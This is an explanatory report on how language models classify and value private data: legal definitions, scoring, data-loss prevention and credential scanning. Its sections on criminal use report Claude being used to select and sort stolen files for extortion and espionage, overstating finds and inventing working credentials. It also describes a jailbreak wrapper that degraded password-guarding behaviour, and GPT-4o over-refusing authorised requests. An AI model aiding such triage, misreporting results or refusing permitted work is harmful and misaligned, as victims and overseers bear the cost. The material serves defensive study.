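# Measuring how well language models judge the sensitivity and value of private data

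## What is judged when a model judges private data?

Language models can read a company's emails, spreadsheets and notes and pick out the ones that contain passwords, personal details or trade secrets. Researchers measure how well a model does this by giving it files with known correct answers and counting how often its answers match. Companies use models this way to prevent leaks, and criminals use them to sort stolen files for extortion.

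A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training until the program predicts text well. Even small models have billions of them. Language models are attractive for judging unstructured files, such as documents, emails, notes, images and scans, because nobody has to write a rule for every form a password or a medical detail can take. The contents of these files do not sit in labelled database fields. A column heading in a payroll database shows that a number is a salary, but the same number may appear in an email complaining about a colleague, where the reader has to work out what it is.

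A model needs more than good reading to judge private data, because the usual definitions of private data depend on facts that are often missing from the file.

### Credentials, personal data and trade secrets

A credential is a secret that grants access to a system, such as a password, a private key or an API key (a string that one program presents to another to get in). The *Glossary* for the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word more narrowly, for the record that ties a person's identity to whatever they log in with. Its nearest term to the everyday sense is "authentication secret". Some of these secrets, such as one-time login codes, help an attacker only briefly, while others let the attacker impersonate the account holder until someone resets the secret.

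A reader can't tell from a password's characters alone whether it is real or still works. The string "Tulip-4471" in a meeting note may open the payroll server today, it may have stopped working in 2023, or a trainer may have made it up for a slide. The surrounding text often gives a strong hint, but only the system's own records can confirm whether the password works and what it opens. Cryptographic keys that come in pairs are also hard to judge, because both keys can look like random characters and the owner may publish one of them freely.

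The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), defines personal data much more broadly. Article 4 defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. The information need not include a name. The full clause, which RGPD's *Article 4 Definitions* reproduces, also mentions identification numbers, location data and online identifiers, and it covers people whom someone could identify only indirectly. Article 9 bars organisations from processing special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists these categories: health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, biometric data that identifies someone, racial or ethnic origin, political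 opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, and trade union membership.

US federal agencies use a related term, "personally identifiable information". *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010), written for NIST, applies it to anything that can distinguish or trace a person and to anything else "linked or linkable" to that person. A list of credit scores alone does not identify anyone, but adding age, address and gender probably makes the people on it identifiable. The extra details may come from another database, public records or a search engine. The guide cites a 2001 finding by Latanya Sweeney that ZIP code and date of birth alone were enough to identify 97% of the names and addresses on a voting list.

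Whether a file holds personal data can therefore depend on who has it. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU considered comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected the comments and passed some of them to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, without the details that would tie each comment to its writer. The Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for every holder, because the lack of those details may effectively prevent others from identifying anyone. The same comments could be personal data for the Board but not for Deloitte, depending on what Deloitte could find out. A model that reads only the comments cannot tell whether they are personal data for whoever holds them.

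The wording of Article 4 is also under negotiation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change under which some data that could identify a person would no longer necessarily count as personal. On 22 October 2026, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states had agreed to keep the existing definition, while the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. If the wording changes, researchers will need to recheck some of the answer keys they wrote under the old definition.

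Whether information is a trade secret depends most heavily on facts outside the data. Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any financial, business, scientific or technical information, from a formula to a prototype, can qualify if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because it is not generally known to people who could profit from it. Until 2016, the test was whether the information was generally known to "the public", but Congress narrowed that group to people who could gain economically. A drying technique that is unknown to the public but that every paint chemist learned as a student would therefore fail the current test.

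EU law has much the same structure. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gave member states their first common definition of a trade secret, according to Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026). Secrecy is judged relative to "the circles that normally deal with" such information, and the information must have commercial value because it is secret. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, exclude trivial information and the ordinary experience and skills that employees gain at work.

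Courts still disagree about the limits of these tests, but even the plain version is hard for a reader to apply. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for US juries, divides the American test into three questions: whether the information is actually secret, whether the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret, and whether the secrecy gives it value. A jury can hear witnesses on each question, while a model usually gets the document and perhaps a "confidential" stamp. The stamp is some evidence of the owner's intentions but very little evidence of what rivals already know.

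Sometimes a model needs to judge a whole collection of data rather than a single document. *The Promise and Perils of Enterprise Data as Trade Secrets* (Chen, 2026) discusses *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a US appeals court did not question that trade secret law could protect a secret compilation of data, even though the public could lawfully obtain every data point in it. A model that checked such a database row by row would find nothing secret.

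### Sensitivity and value

A file can matter because it is sensitive or because it is valuable, and the two are easy to confuse. Knowing what kind of data the file holds is not enough to judge either. Sensitivity is how much harm disclosing the information would do to the people or organisation it concerns. Value is what the information is worth to a particular party, such as its owner, a rival, a regulator or a criminal, so a question about value must name the party.

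McCallister and colleagues provide a usable three-level scale for sensitivity. At the low level, a breach causes inconvenience, such as having to change a telephone number. The moderate level covers identity theft, public humiliation, discrimination and the possibility of blackmail. The high level covers serious physical, social or financial harm, up to loss of life or livelihood.

They also describe three lists with identical fields: name, address and phone number. One holds newsletter subscribers, another people who have filed for retirement benefits, and the last undercover police officers. They rate the lists low, moderate and high respectively, based on context alone. A directory of staff phone numbers that an organisation publishes needs no confidentiality, even though it consists entirely of personal data. A detector that recognises names and phone numbers perfectly would give the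 same result for all four documents.

Data can be sensitive without being valuable, or the reverse. Suppose an employee of a small paint maker writes to her manager about a miscarriage. Disclosure could hurt her badly, but the letter wouldn't give a thief access to an account or help a competing firm, and it would be hard to sell. A thief could still use it for blackmail, which is one reason sensitivity and value are hard to separate fully. The same firm has a table of curing temperatures for a coating it has not yet launched. The table names nobody and is harmless to individuals, but it is sensitive for the firm because it might spare a rival months of trials.

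The law mixes the two. In the Directive's recitals, the European Parliament and Council treat likely harm to the holder as one sign that information has commercial value. They also mention cases where "no market value can be established", which makes it hard for the holder to prove lost profits. If a court with access to both sides' accounts cannot always put a price on a secret, benchmark designers should not expect to find a true price for every file.

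### Four tasks

Someone who gives a model a folder can ask it to find the private items, label each with its type, rank the files by importance, or estimate what a file is worth to a given party. The tasks get harder roughly in that order, because each requires more knowledge of the world outside the folder. There are exceptions, since ranking a payroll sheet above a canteen menu is easier than finding the one secret number in a laboratory notebook, which even a specialist may miss.

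Finding can lean on form. Email addresses and card numbers follow patterns, and older tools search for those patterns directly. Labelling takes some understanding, since a nine-digit number might be a tax identifier or a part number. Even a correct label leaves open whether the item is sensitive, and Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025), in *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, build their method around that gap. They write the quantity to estimate as

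P(V = sensitive | C_E, C_I)

which is the probability that a set of values V is sensitive, given the context inside the document (C_I) and the context outside it (C_E). Inside context includes neighbouring columns. Outside context includes a data policy or the country that the data comes from: hospital coordinates may be harmless in a peaceful region and dangerous in a war.

In one procedure, "detect-then-reflect", the model first labels the type of each table column from its name and a few values. For each column with a type that might be sensitive, it then looks at the whole table to decide whether the column really is sensitive. It can therefore mark a home address as sensitive but not an office address. On 66 real tables with 2,061 hand-labelled columns, the procedure found 94% of the sensitive columns, compared with 63% for commercial tools.

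However, the 94% figure comes from a test on tables, where "highly sensitive" meant that a column definitively identifies a person. McCallister and colleagues treat identifiability as only one of six factors in judging harm, alongside others such as context of use and legal duties. The figure is therefore good evidence of how well a model finds and labels private data, but weaker evidence of how well it judges how much harm a leak would do.

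Ranking is the core of triage, the sorting of many files so that the most important come first. It requires comparing unlike things, such as a working administrator password and 300 medical records. The NIST guide offers no formula for this. It advises weighing the factors together and allows one to override another. For example, a very large number of records may raise the impact level, but a small number is no reason to lower it. Researchers also need separate measures for ranking because a yes-or-no score ignores order.

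Estimating worth depends less on the text itself than the other judgments do. It requires specifying who the information would be worth something to and having some idea of what that party could do with it. Nearly all of a credential's worth comes from the system it gives access to, which the model may never see.

### Recognising a secret and keeping it

All four tasks concern recognition. Keeping a secret is a separate ability, but results on one are easily mistaken for results on the other. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (Sam, Robey and colleagues, 2025) tests the second ability with PasswordEval, a benchmark of 500 invented scenarios. In each, the model's standing instructions contain a password and a snippet of confidential information, which the model should reveal only to a user who supplies the password. Because the instructions state what is secret,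 the benchmark doesn't test whether the model can recognise it.

Some models still failed. Qwen-3 4B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters and run it without the developer's supervision), gave away the password in 36% of the requests that lacked it, while GPT-4o and o3 never did. When the testers wrapped the request in a fixed text meant to persuade the model to ignore its rules, the share of unauthorised requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled correctly fell from 100% to 40.4%. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer often put the confidential material there. All of these models now have successors, so the rates are out of date, but the reason for treating the two abilities separately still holds.

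GPT-4o failed in the opposite way. It leaked nothing, but it gave the snippet to users with the correct password only 83.4% of the time, and only 37.8% of the time when the request came inside the manipulative text. Sam and colleagues suspect that its training taught it to refuse anything that resembles a known trick. Refusals can also distort tests of recognition, because a model that refuses to sort a folder may still be able to sort it.

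### Scoring the answers

For the simplest question, whether a file is sensitive or not, every answer falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a sensitive file that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a sensitive file that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless file that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless file that it passes over. Four common scores follow from the counts:

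- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly sensitive items that the model finds.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are truly sensitive.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single number that stays low if either of the two is low.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that the model flags by mistake.

An invented folder from the paint maker serves as an example. The firm counts a file as sensitive if disclosing it would do real harm to the firm or to someone mentioned in it.

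| File | Contents and background | Correct answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server notes | Working password for the accounts server | Sensitive: credential | Sensitive: credential | TP |
| Printer manual | Sample password, which works nowhere | Not sensitive | Sensitive: credential | FP |
| Sick-leave sheet | Names and diagnoses of twelve employees | Sensitive: personal data | Sensitive: personal data | TP |
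| Staff phone list | Names and work numbers, also on the firm's website | Not sensitive | Sensitive: personal data | FP |
| Supplier prices | Confidential negotiated prices, with sales contacts | Sensitive: trade secret | Sensitive: personal data | TP |
| Batch 27 | Curing temperatures for the unlaunched coating | Sensitive: trade secret | Not sensitive | FN |
| Canteen menu | Next week's lunches | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | TN |
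| Press release | Announcement from last spring | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | TN |
| Safety sheet | Handling advice that every customer receives | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | TN |
| Closing dates | Public holidays for the year | Not sensitive | Not sensitive | TN |

The counts are TP = 3, FN = 1, FP = 2 and TN = 4. Recall is 3/4, or 75%. Precision is 3/5, or 60%. F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35, or about 0.67, and the false-positive rate is 2/6, or about 33%.

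Both false alarms and the miss depend on facts outside the text. The manual does not state that the password is a dummy, the phone list does not mention the website, and nothing in Batch 27 shows that rivals would want those temperatures. The supplier prices count as a success even though the model gave the wrong reason, noticing the sales contacts and overlooking the prices. The model therefore found three of the four sensitive files but labelled only two correctly. Recall gives missing Batch 27 the same weight as missing any other sensitive file, though it may be the most valuable file in the folder.

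A model that flagged all ten files would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only 40% and its false-positive rate would be 100%, so recall on its own is close to meaningless. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all files that are truly sensitive, which is usually far below the four in ten in this folder.

Refusals can distort the scores as well. Suppose the model had declined to read the sick-leave sheet because it contains diagnoses. A tester who records the refusal as "not sensitive" gets a recall of 2/4, or 50%, and one who drops the file from the count gets 2/3, or 67%. Neither number shows whether the model could have recognised the sheet as sensitive, so the tester has to report refusals separately.

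## Who uses this skill, and for what?

The same recall and precision can be good enough for one user and useless to another, because users differ in how much missed files and false alarms harm them. A company that checks outgoing email has to limit false alarms, a hospital working out whose records a thief has copied worries mostly about missed files, and an extortionist can tolerate many of both.

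### Protecting data

Data-loss prevention (DLP) tools find sensitive data in an organisation and stop it from leaving. When an employee attaches a spreadsheet to an outgoing email, the tool scans it and lets it through, prompts the employee to confirm, or blocks it. Older tools search for patterns and for copies of documents that someone has registered as confidential. Neither method catches a new memo that discusses an unannounced merger in ordinary words, but a language model might.

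A model that screens outgoing email has to be fast and rarely flag harmless messages. If a firm sends 20,000 emails a day, almost all harmless, a false-positive rate of 2% would interrupt about 400 of them, and employees who see that many warnings soon learn to click past them. The model also needs the recipient's identity, since a payroll file can be sent to the firm's accountant but not to a customer.

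DLP tools can also scan stored files. Speed matters less here, and the scan shows staff where the sensitive material is, so they can delete old copies and restrict access to the rest. Самусенко (2026) reports in *ИИ-вымогатели* ("AI extortionists") that Maxim Mikulenko, an analyst at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, recommends doing this before an attack. He also advises companies to watch their networks for sudden transfers of hundreds of gigabytes. The advice is sensible, though Positive Technologies has a commercial interest in it because it sells products for both jobs. Watching for large transfers doesn't require anyone to judge what the files contain.

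Scanning for leaked credentials is a narrower job. Programmers paste API keys into code while testing and forget to remove them, and colleagues send each other passwords in chat messages. The scanner has to find these strings and separate the working ones from samples and expired ones. The owner can settle doubtful cases by checking with the system that issued the credential, and can then cancel and replace it. A false alarm takes only a few minutes to deal with, while a miss may let someone into the whole network, so the owner wants high recall and can accept mediocre precision.

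Criminals also search for exposed credentials. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes a French-speaking operator who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for credentials that developers had left inside. The results, together with a second stream of stolen access tokens, led to most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic links to this operator. The scanner was an existing tool that security teams also use, so the case provides little evidence of how well language models find credentials, but it does show the harm that an overlooked credential can cause.

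After a breach, an organisation has to work out whose data the thief took. Under the UK's version of the GDPR, it has 72 hours from becoming aware of a notifiable breach to report it to the regulator, and Insurance Business' *Ransomware gangs are using AI to fake your clients' legal exposure* points out that this period starts long before the investigation is finished. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell the people concerned when a breach is likely to put them at high risk.

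The reviewers need a list of people, which is harder to produce than a list of files. The model has to match "M. Keller" in a sick-leave sheet, "Maria" in an email and employee 2207 in a payroll export to the same woman, record what each file reveals about her, and find an address to write to. Recall for people can also differ a lot from recall for files. If a model caught 90% of the places where someone appears, and its misses were independent, it would miss one in ten people who appear in a single stolen file but only one in a thousand who appear in three. In practice the misses cluster. For example, a model that can't read scanned forms will miss everyone who appears only on scanned forms.

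Reviewers can't notify everybody to be safe, either, because a letter that wrongly tells someone her diagnosis has leaked is itself harmful. People who get a breach letter immediately ask what the thief took and how it affects them, and Snape (2026), in *Ransomware's new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, lists notifying them before the organisation knows the answers among the most significant mistakes it can make.

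### What criminals have done with it

Criminals used stolen data as leverage before they had language models to read it. In a press release on ransomware gangs' pressure tactics, the security company Sophos (2024) warned that, along with cyberattacks, businesses now had to worry about lost trade secrets and illegal activity by their own employees. But someone had to read the stolen files to find such things, and a large theft can include millions of files. The public evidence that models now do this reading comes from incident reports, apart from academic work on the economics of mining private email and a ransomware prototype built in a laboratory.

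Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes the clearest early case. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data instead of encrypting the victims' systems as ransomware gangs traditionally do. Claude helped decide which data to take, then organised the stolen files, which included medical records, bank details and export-controlled defence documents. It also analysed the victims' financial records to help set the ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to over $500,000.

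One person with a model therefore did work that would otherwise have needed several people, some of them able to read financial accounts. It is much less clear how well the model did this work. Anthropic doesn't report how many files Claude judged correctly or whether any victim paid. The ransom notes and analyses it published are simulations, so nobody can grade them either.

The same report describes a criminal who used Claude on stealer logs, the records that password-stealing malware sends back from an infected computer. These logs include the websites the owner visits and the passwords saved in the browser. Claude sorted the sites into categories and helped build a profile of each victim's interests and habits, which the criminal then showed off on a Russian-language forum. Here Claude was used to assess people rather than documents. A list of visited sites can, as a whole, reveal a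 great deal about a person even if no single entry is sensitive, much as a compilation of public facts can be a trade secret.

Spies can use this skill to find data with intelligence value. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At one technology company, the attackers had it search databases, pick out proprietary information and sort it by intelligence value. In Anthropic's example, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a human operator then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

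This is also the only one of the three cases with evidence about accuracy. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. A file alone can't show whether credentials work or whether information is public. The attackers had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so it is unclear how often to expect these mistakes.

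By 2026 the practice had spread well beyond a few prominent cases. Anthropic found that a Russian espionage group with a particular interest in military drone technology had used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* describes a breach of the Mexican government in which an attacker sent data from 305 internal servers to OpenAI's models and got back 2,597 reports on how the servers were set up. The reports helped the attacker navigate the servers, which is a different task from ranking documents by the harm they could do.

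The largest count comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of the account holders, 55.9% had used Claude for a technique called "data from local system", which means collecting files from a compromised machine. The figure is at best an upper limit on how many of them used the model for triage, because people can collect files without judging them. It also covers only banned accounts with detailed records, not all attackers.

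### Extortion groups in 2026

TITAN, a group that surfaced in April 2026, supplies ransomware to other criminals for a 10% cut. It advertises a system, run on its own hardware, that sorts stolen documents by sensitivity at up to 700 GB an hour, according to Cyber Security News' *Ransomware Gang Claims AI Can Analyze 700GB of Stolen Data Every Hour* (2026). The group says the system recognises financial, legal and personal information, trade secrets and correspondence, and assesses the victim's exposure under more than 50 privacy frameworks. Cyberxtron, the security firm behind the analysis, counted 24 listed victims in ten countries and noted that nobody had independently tested the platform.

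Even if the speed is real, it is little evidence of the skill. Seven hundred gigabytes might be a couple of hundred films or more than ten million short emails, and a simple keyword search can also process a lot of data in an hour. TITAN has published nothing comparable to recall or precision. It also has reason to exaggerate, because it wants to recruit partners and frighten victims. Black Kite's *AI and Ransomware* treats the claims mainly as branding, which seems the safest interpretation until someone examines the system.

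Leaked chats are better evidence of what criminals want, since members of a group have less reason to advertise to each other. In May 2026 a seller offered internal messages from The Gentlemen, which had claimed 328 victims since January and was the second most active ransomware group of the year. KELA's *Inside The Gentlemen Leak* (2026) found that one member had suggested running an open-weight model on rented hardware to process hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, but it does not show that anyone did so. The purposes KELA mentions, identifying control panels and working out routes of access, have more to do with breaking in further than with picking the most embarrassing document. Самусенко reported that Positive Technologies' researchers read the chats more broadly and saw an interest in finding valuable files to put pressure on victims.

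Arran Roberts and Alexandra O'Hare are lawyers at Kennedys, a firm that advises companies after cyberattacks. They told Snape in July 2026 that they had seen established ransomware groups begin sending AI-generated analyses of the victim's legal position, with a list of the data supposedly stolen and the regulatory consequences. One analysis cited the maximum penalties that could apply in theory but did not account for the type of data involved or the mitigating factors that a regulator would normally weigh.

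By the definitions used here, that analysis judged sensitivity badly, though it may have worked well as a threat. Roberts said that nobody outside the groups knows how they produce these documents, or even whether they hold the files they describe. Some of the analyses may rest on guesses about what such a company would normally keep. The lawyers did find one use for them: the forensic team can use a reference to a particular folder to decide where to look first.

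Insurance Business cautions that all of this is the experience of two lawyers at one firm, and O'Hare said the tactic was not yet widespread. She said only larger groups use it because running stolen data through a model at scale still takes more time and money than most small attackers have. Irina Mezheneva, an engineer at the Russian security company Gazinformservice, told Samusenko in October that automatic classification tools are available and inexpensive. They may both be right, since labelling files by type is much cheaper than having a capable model read each one closely.

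### Which side gains more?

The usual case for the attacker starts from unequal needs. An extortionist needs a few damaging files, while a defender has to find nearly all of them. A small calculation shows how large the gap can be. Let r be the chance that a model finds any given damaging file, let k be the number of such files, and assume that each find is independent of the others. Then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − r)^k

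P(all) = r^k

| Chance of finding each file (r) | At least one of 5 | All 5 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | almost 0 |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% | almost 0 |
| 95% | over 99.99% | 77.4% | 0.6% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 95.1% | 36.6% |

An attacker using a model that misses half of the files it should find will still almost always get something. A defender needs to find every file and will almost never do so with that model. Even a model with 99% recall will usually miss at least one of 100 files.

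However, the same numbers also support the opposite conclusion, that better models mostly help defenders. Raising the chance of finding each file from 50% to 99% barely changes the attacker's chance of finding at least one, which was already near certainty, but it raises the defender's chance of finding all five from 3% to 95%. On this view, attackers have had the easier job for years, since one who needs only a few valuable files could often find them by searching for "passport" or "confidential".

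That reply is weaker because attackers would prefer the most damaging file to just any damaging one, and they may be looking for it in a language they can't read or an industry they don't understand. Models also save labour, which matters to a group with dozens of victims. Insurance Business notes that companies have long reassured themselves that stolen data is too messy for anyone to exploit, and that this argument weakens if AI can extract usable personal information from unstructured files. So attackers do gain by reading more data with less labour, but the table doesn't capture that gain.

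The claim that defenders need to find nearly all their sensitive data is truer for some kinds of data than for others. If 100 leaked passwords open the same server, an attacker can still get in after 99 of them are cancelled. With personal data, the harm grows with the number of people exposed. A clinic that finds and deletes 80% of its forgotten patient lists has protected most of the people on them, even though a thief could still steal the rest.

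An extortionist may not even need to find sensitive data, because the worst-case analyses that Kennedys saw could frighten a company whether or not the sender had read its files. But only around 20% of victims were paying ransoms by the end of 2025, a record low, according to figures from the negotiation firm Coveware cited by Insurance Business. A victim can more easily call a bluff if it can quickly search its own copy of the data for whatever the attacker claims to hold, and a model can help with that search.

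Defenders also have the advantage of knowing their own organisation. The paint maker's security team can ask the laboratory whether the curing temperatures are secret, and can check whether a password still works without setting off an alarm. In the espionage case, the model invented some finds and overstated others, which suggests how much less reliable a model's judgments are without such knowledge.

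But a thief who copies a whole shared drive also gets much of this knowledge, because the drive holds organisation charts, contracts and emails in which managers explain their worries. If the company has labelled its most sensitive files, the labels also help the thief find them. The security team may know less than one would hope, since the person who understands the curing temperatures works in the laboratory and may never have spoken to the team.

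Knowing what data is worth to its owner is not enough to judge what it is worth to a criminal. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* describes how The Gentlemen used data stolen from a British software consultancy to attack a company in Turkey. They then told the Turkish company that the intrusion had come from the British side and encouraged it to consider suing. If the consultancy had ranked its files by the harm their loss would do to itself, it could easily have ranked that material low.

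The defender's best advantage is probably time, because a company can cancel a credential, delete an old spreadsheet or lock a folder months before anyone breaks in. An attacker can only sort what is still there. Acting early works very well for credentials but less well for a formula that the factory uses every day, because the company can't cancel or delete it.

DLP tools also fail when the data sits on someone else's computers. One of the criminal groups that Anthropic tracked broke into a software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Those customers could have had excellent DLP tools on their own networks and still lost the data. There is also little time to sort data by sensitivity once an attack begins. In another case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three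 hours.

Finally, defenders can test a model on files whose correct labels they know, correct its false alarms and adjust it to the firm's own jargon. Attackers rarely have correct labels for a victim's files, but they can also adapt a model. Members of The Gentlemen shared an open-weight model that someone had modified so that it would not refuse requests. If a defender uses a hosted model, it may refuse to process the files that need protecting.

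Open-weight models matter even more for oversight. When a criminal uses a hosted model, the provider can see the requests, ban the account and warn the victims. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have safeguards that block some prohibited activity, including mass data theft, as it happens. These protections don't apply when criminals run a model on their own hardware. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware* predicts that the top ransomware groups will move to self-hosted models for this reason. Most of the documented cases come from Anthropic, which can see only the use of its own models, so the reliance on Claude in those cases is not evidence against this forecast.

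Providers can't fully monitor hosted models either, because some criminals steal API keys from companies that pay for AI, which makes their activity appear to come from the legitimate customer. Anthropic found that one group did this for about three weeks with a single key. Open-weight models are also useful to defenders. For example, a hospital can use one to sort patient records on its own machines without sending them to an outside company. Removing such models would hurt careful users too, though it is hard to say whether they would lose more or less than criminals would.

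People who study these attacks mostly say that AI has sped them up. SentinelLABS sees criminals working measurably faster and at greater volume, including when they triage stolen data, but does not see a fundamental change in ransomware. The practitioners in *SANS Stay Ahead of Ransomware August 2026* (DeGrazia, 2026) similarly say that AI gives defenders less time to detect and respond to attacks, while the core advice on patching, hardening and monitoring stays the same.

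A better model probably helps defenders more than attackers when the data is credentials, provided the defender runs the scan first, because a cancelled password is worthless to everyone who has stolen it. With personal data and trade secrets, the gains are more even and attackers may benefit more, especially when a supplier holds the files. A company can't take back a stolen diagnosis or formula, and the thief can sort the same copy again whenever a better model comes out.

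## How well do models find credentials?

In tests on short pieces of text, most language models find nearly every password and key, including many that older scanners miss. They are worse at telling real credentials from samples, and in real web code a human analyst still finds some credentials that every tool misses.

### How older scanners work

Most older scanners rely on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a piece of text. For example, the expression for a company's API keys might match a fixed prefix followed by at least ten letters and digits. This works well for credentials that a company issues in a fixed format, but a regular expression ignores meaning. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) reports that the expression for keys from Stripe, a payment company, also matched a dummy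 key made of the right prefix and a row of ones.

Passwords have no fixed format, so scanners also use rules that look for telltale words. One rule that Basak and colleagues examined looked for strings ending in "key" or "token". It flagged placeholders such as "testkey" and missed real keys when the word came before them. Another rule flagged part of a web address as a GitLab access token because it had the right length and the word "gitlab" appeared nearby.

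Scanners can also measure how random a string looks, since computers usually generate keys at random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

The sum is over the distinct characters in the string, and p_i is the fraction of the string made up of character i. The result is in bits per character. A string of identical characters scores 0, and a string of n characters scores at most log₂ n, which it reaches when no character repeats.

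Take "Tulip-4471", the password from the meeting note. It has ten characters. The 4 appears twice, so its share is 0.2, and each of the other eight characters has a share of 0.1:

H = 8 × 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.2 × log₂ 5 ≈ 2.66 + 0.46 = 3.12

By default, Yelp's open-source scanner *detect secrets* uses a threshold of 4.5 bits for strings in base64, a common way of writing keys as letters and digits. No ten-character password can reach that threshold, however random it is, because the maximum for ten characters is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. A string needs at least 23 characters to reach it. Users can lower the threshold, but this causes more false alarms, according to the scanner's documentation. Yelp (2018) acknowledged that the method may miss bad passwords because it assumes some randomness.

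High entropy is also weak evidence that a string is a credential. In an example from Basak and colleagues, the harmless phrase "ThisIsAReallyLongString" has an entropy of about 4.1 bits, almost the same as a random-looking 47-character string.

Suppose a manager at the paint maker writes, "The accounts server still opens with Tulip-4471, please don't tell the interns." The password has no fixed format and low entropy, and the message contains none of the usual keywords. All three methods miss it, though any colleague would understand the message immediately.

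### Using models to filter what scanners find

Basak, Neil and colleagues (2023) built *SecretBench*, the standard test for scanners, from strings in public code. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with 761 regular expressions and selected 818 repositories, or project folders. They then ran two scanners, TruffleHog and Gitleaks, which extracted 97,479 candidate strings. Two of the researchers read each candidate in context and judged 15,084 to be true secrets.

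For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try any of the credentials, so the labels they treated as correct are judgments. They asked developers about a sample of these labels. Of the 56 who replied, 44 fully agreed, six disagreed and six were unsure.

Basak, Cox and colleagues compared nine scanners and found that none did well on both precision and recall. Gitleaks found 88% of the distinct secrets, but only 46% of its alerts were correct. The 88% is inflated because the researchers had used Gitleaks to help choose the candidates. GitHub's scanner had 75% precision and 36% recall. Five of the nine had precision below 7%, so more than 93% of their alerts were false alarms.

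Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, used language models to remove false alarms from regular-expression searches. The regular expressions pick out candidates, then a model reads each one with about 200 characters of surrounding code and decides whether it is a real secret. They tested this on 3,000 candidates from SecretBench, half of them real, so flagging every candidate would give 50% precision.

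They tested two large models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and five small ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also trained the small models further (fine-tuning) on 24,000 labelled candidates. The table gives F1 scores for both large models and two of the small ones.

| Model | No examples in the request | Several examples | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.94 | not tested |
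| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Without examples or fine-tuning, the small models did about as well as random guessing. After fine-tuning, Llama missed 37 of 1,500 secrets and raised four false alarms. Some of the 37 were arguably not mistakes, since SecretBench labels certain public keys as secrets and the model did not.

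These results probably overstate how well the models find credentials. SecretBench repeats many strings, and only about 4,000 of its true secrets are distinct. A random split could easily put copies of one secret in both the training and the test set, which would favour the fine-tuned models. The even mix of real and false candidates also raises precision. GPT-4o had 93% precision when given several examples. At the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 72% on the full SecretBench, where 15% of candidates are real.

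GPT-4o was worse at naming the type of secret than at recognising one. Given only true secrets, it correctly labelled 94% of private keys but 72% of passwords and none of the few usernames. The fine-tuned Mistral model labelled every password and username correctly.

The main weakness is that the models saw only strings that regular expressions or scanners had already found. The manager's message about the accounts server would not have been in the test, so no model could lose points for missing it. SecretBench has 5,789 private keys, which are easy to describe with a regular expression, and only 150 passwords. The study is good evidence that models can remove a scanner's false alarms, but it can't show whether they find credentials that scanners miss.

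### Hiding invented credentials in real text

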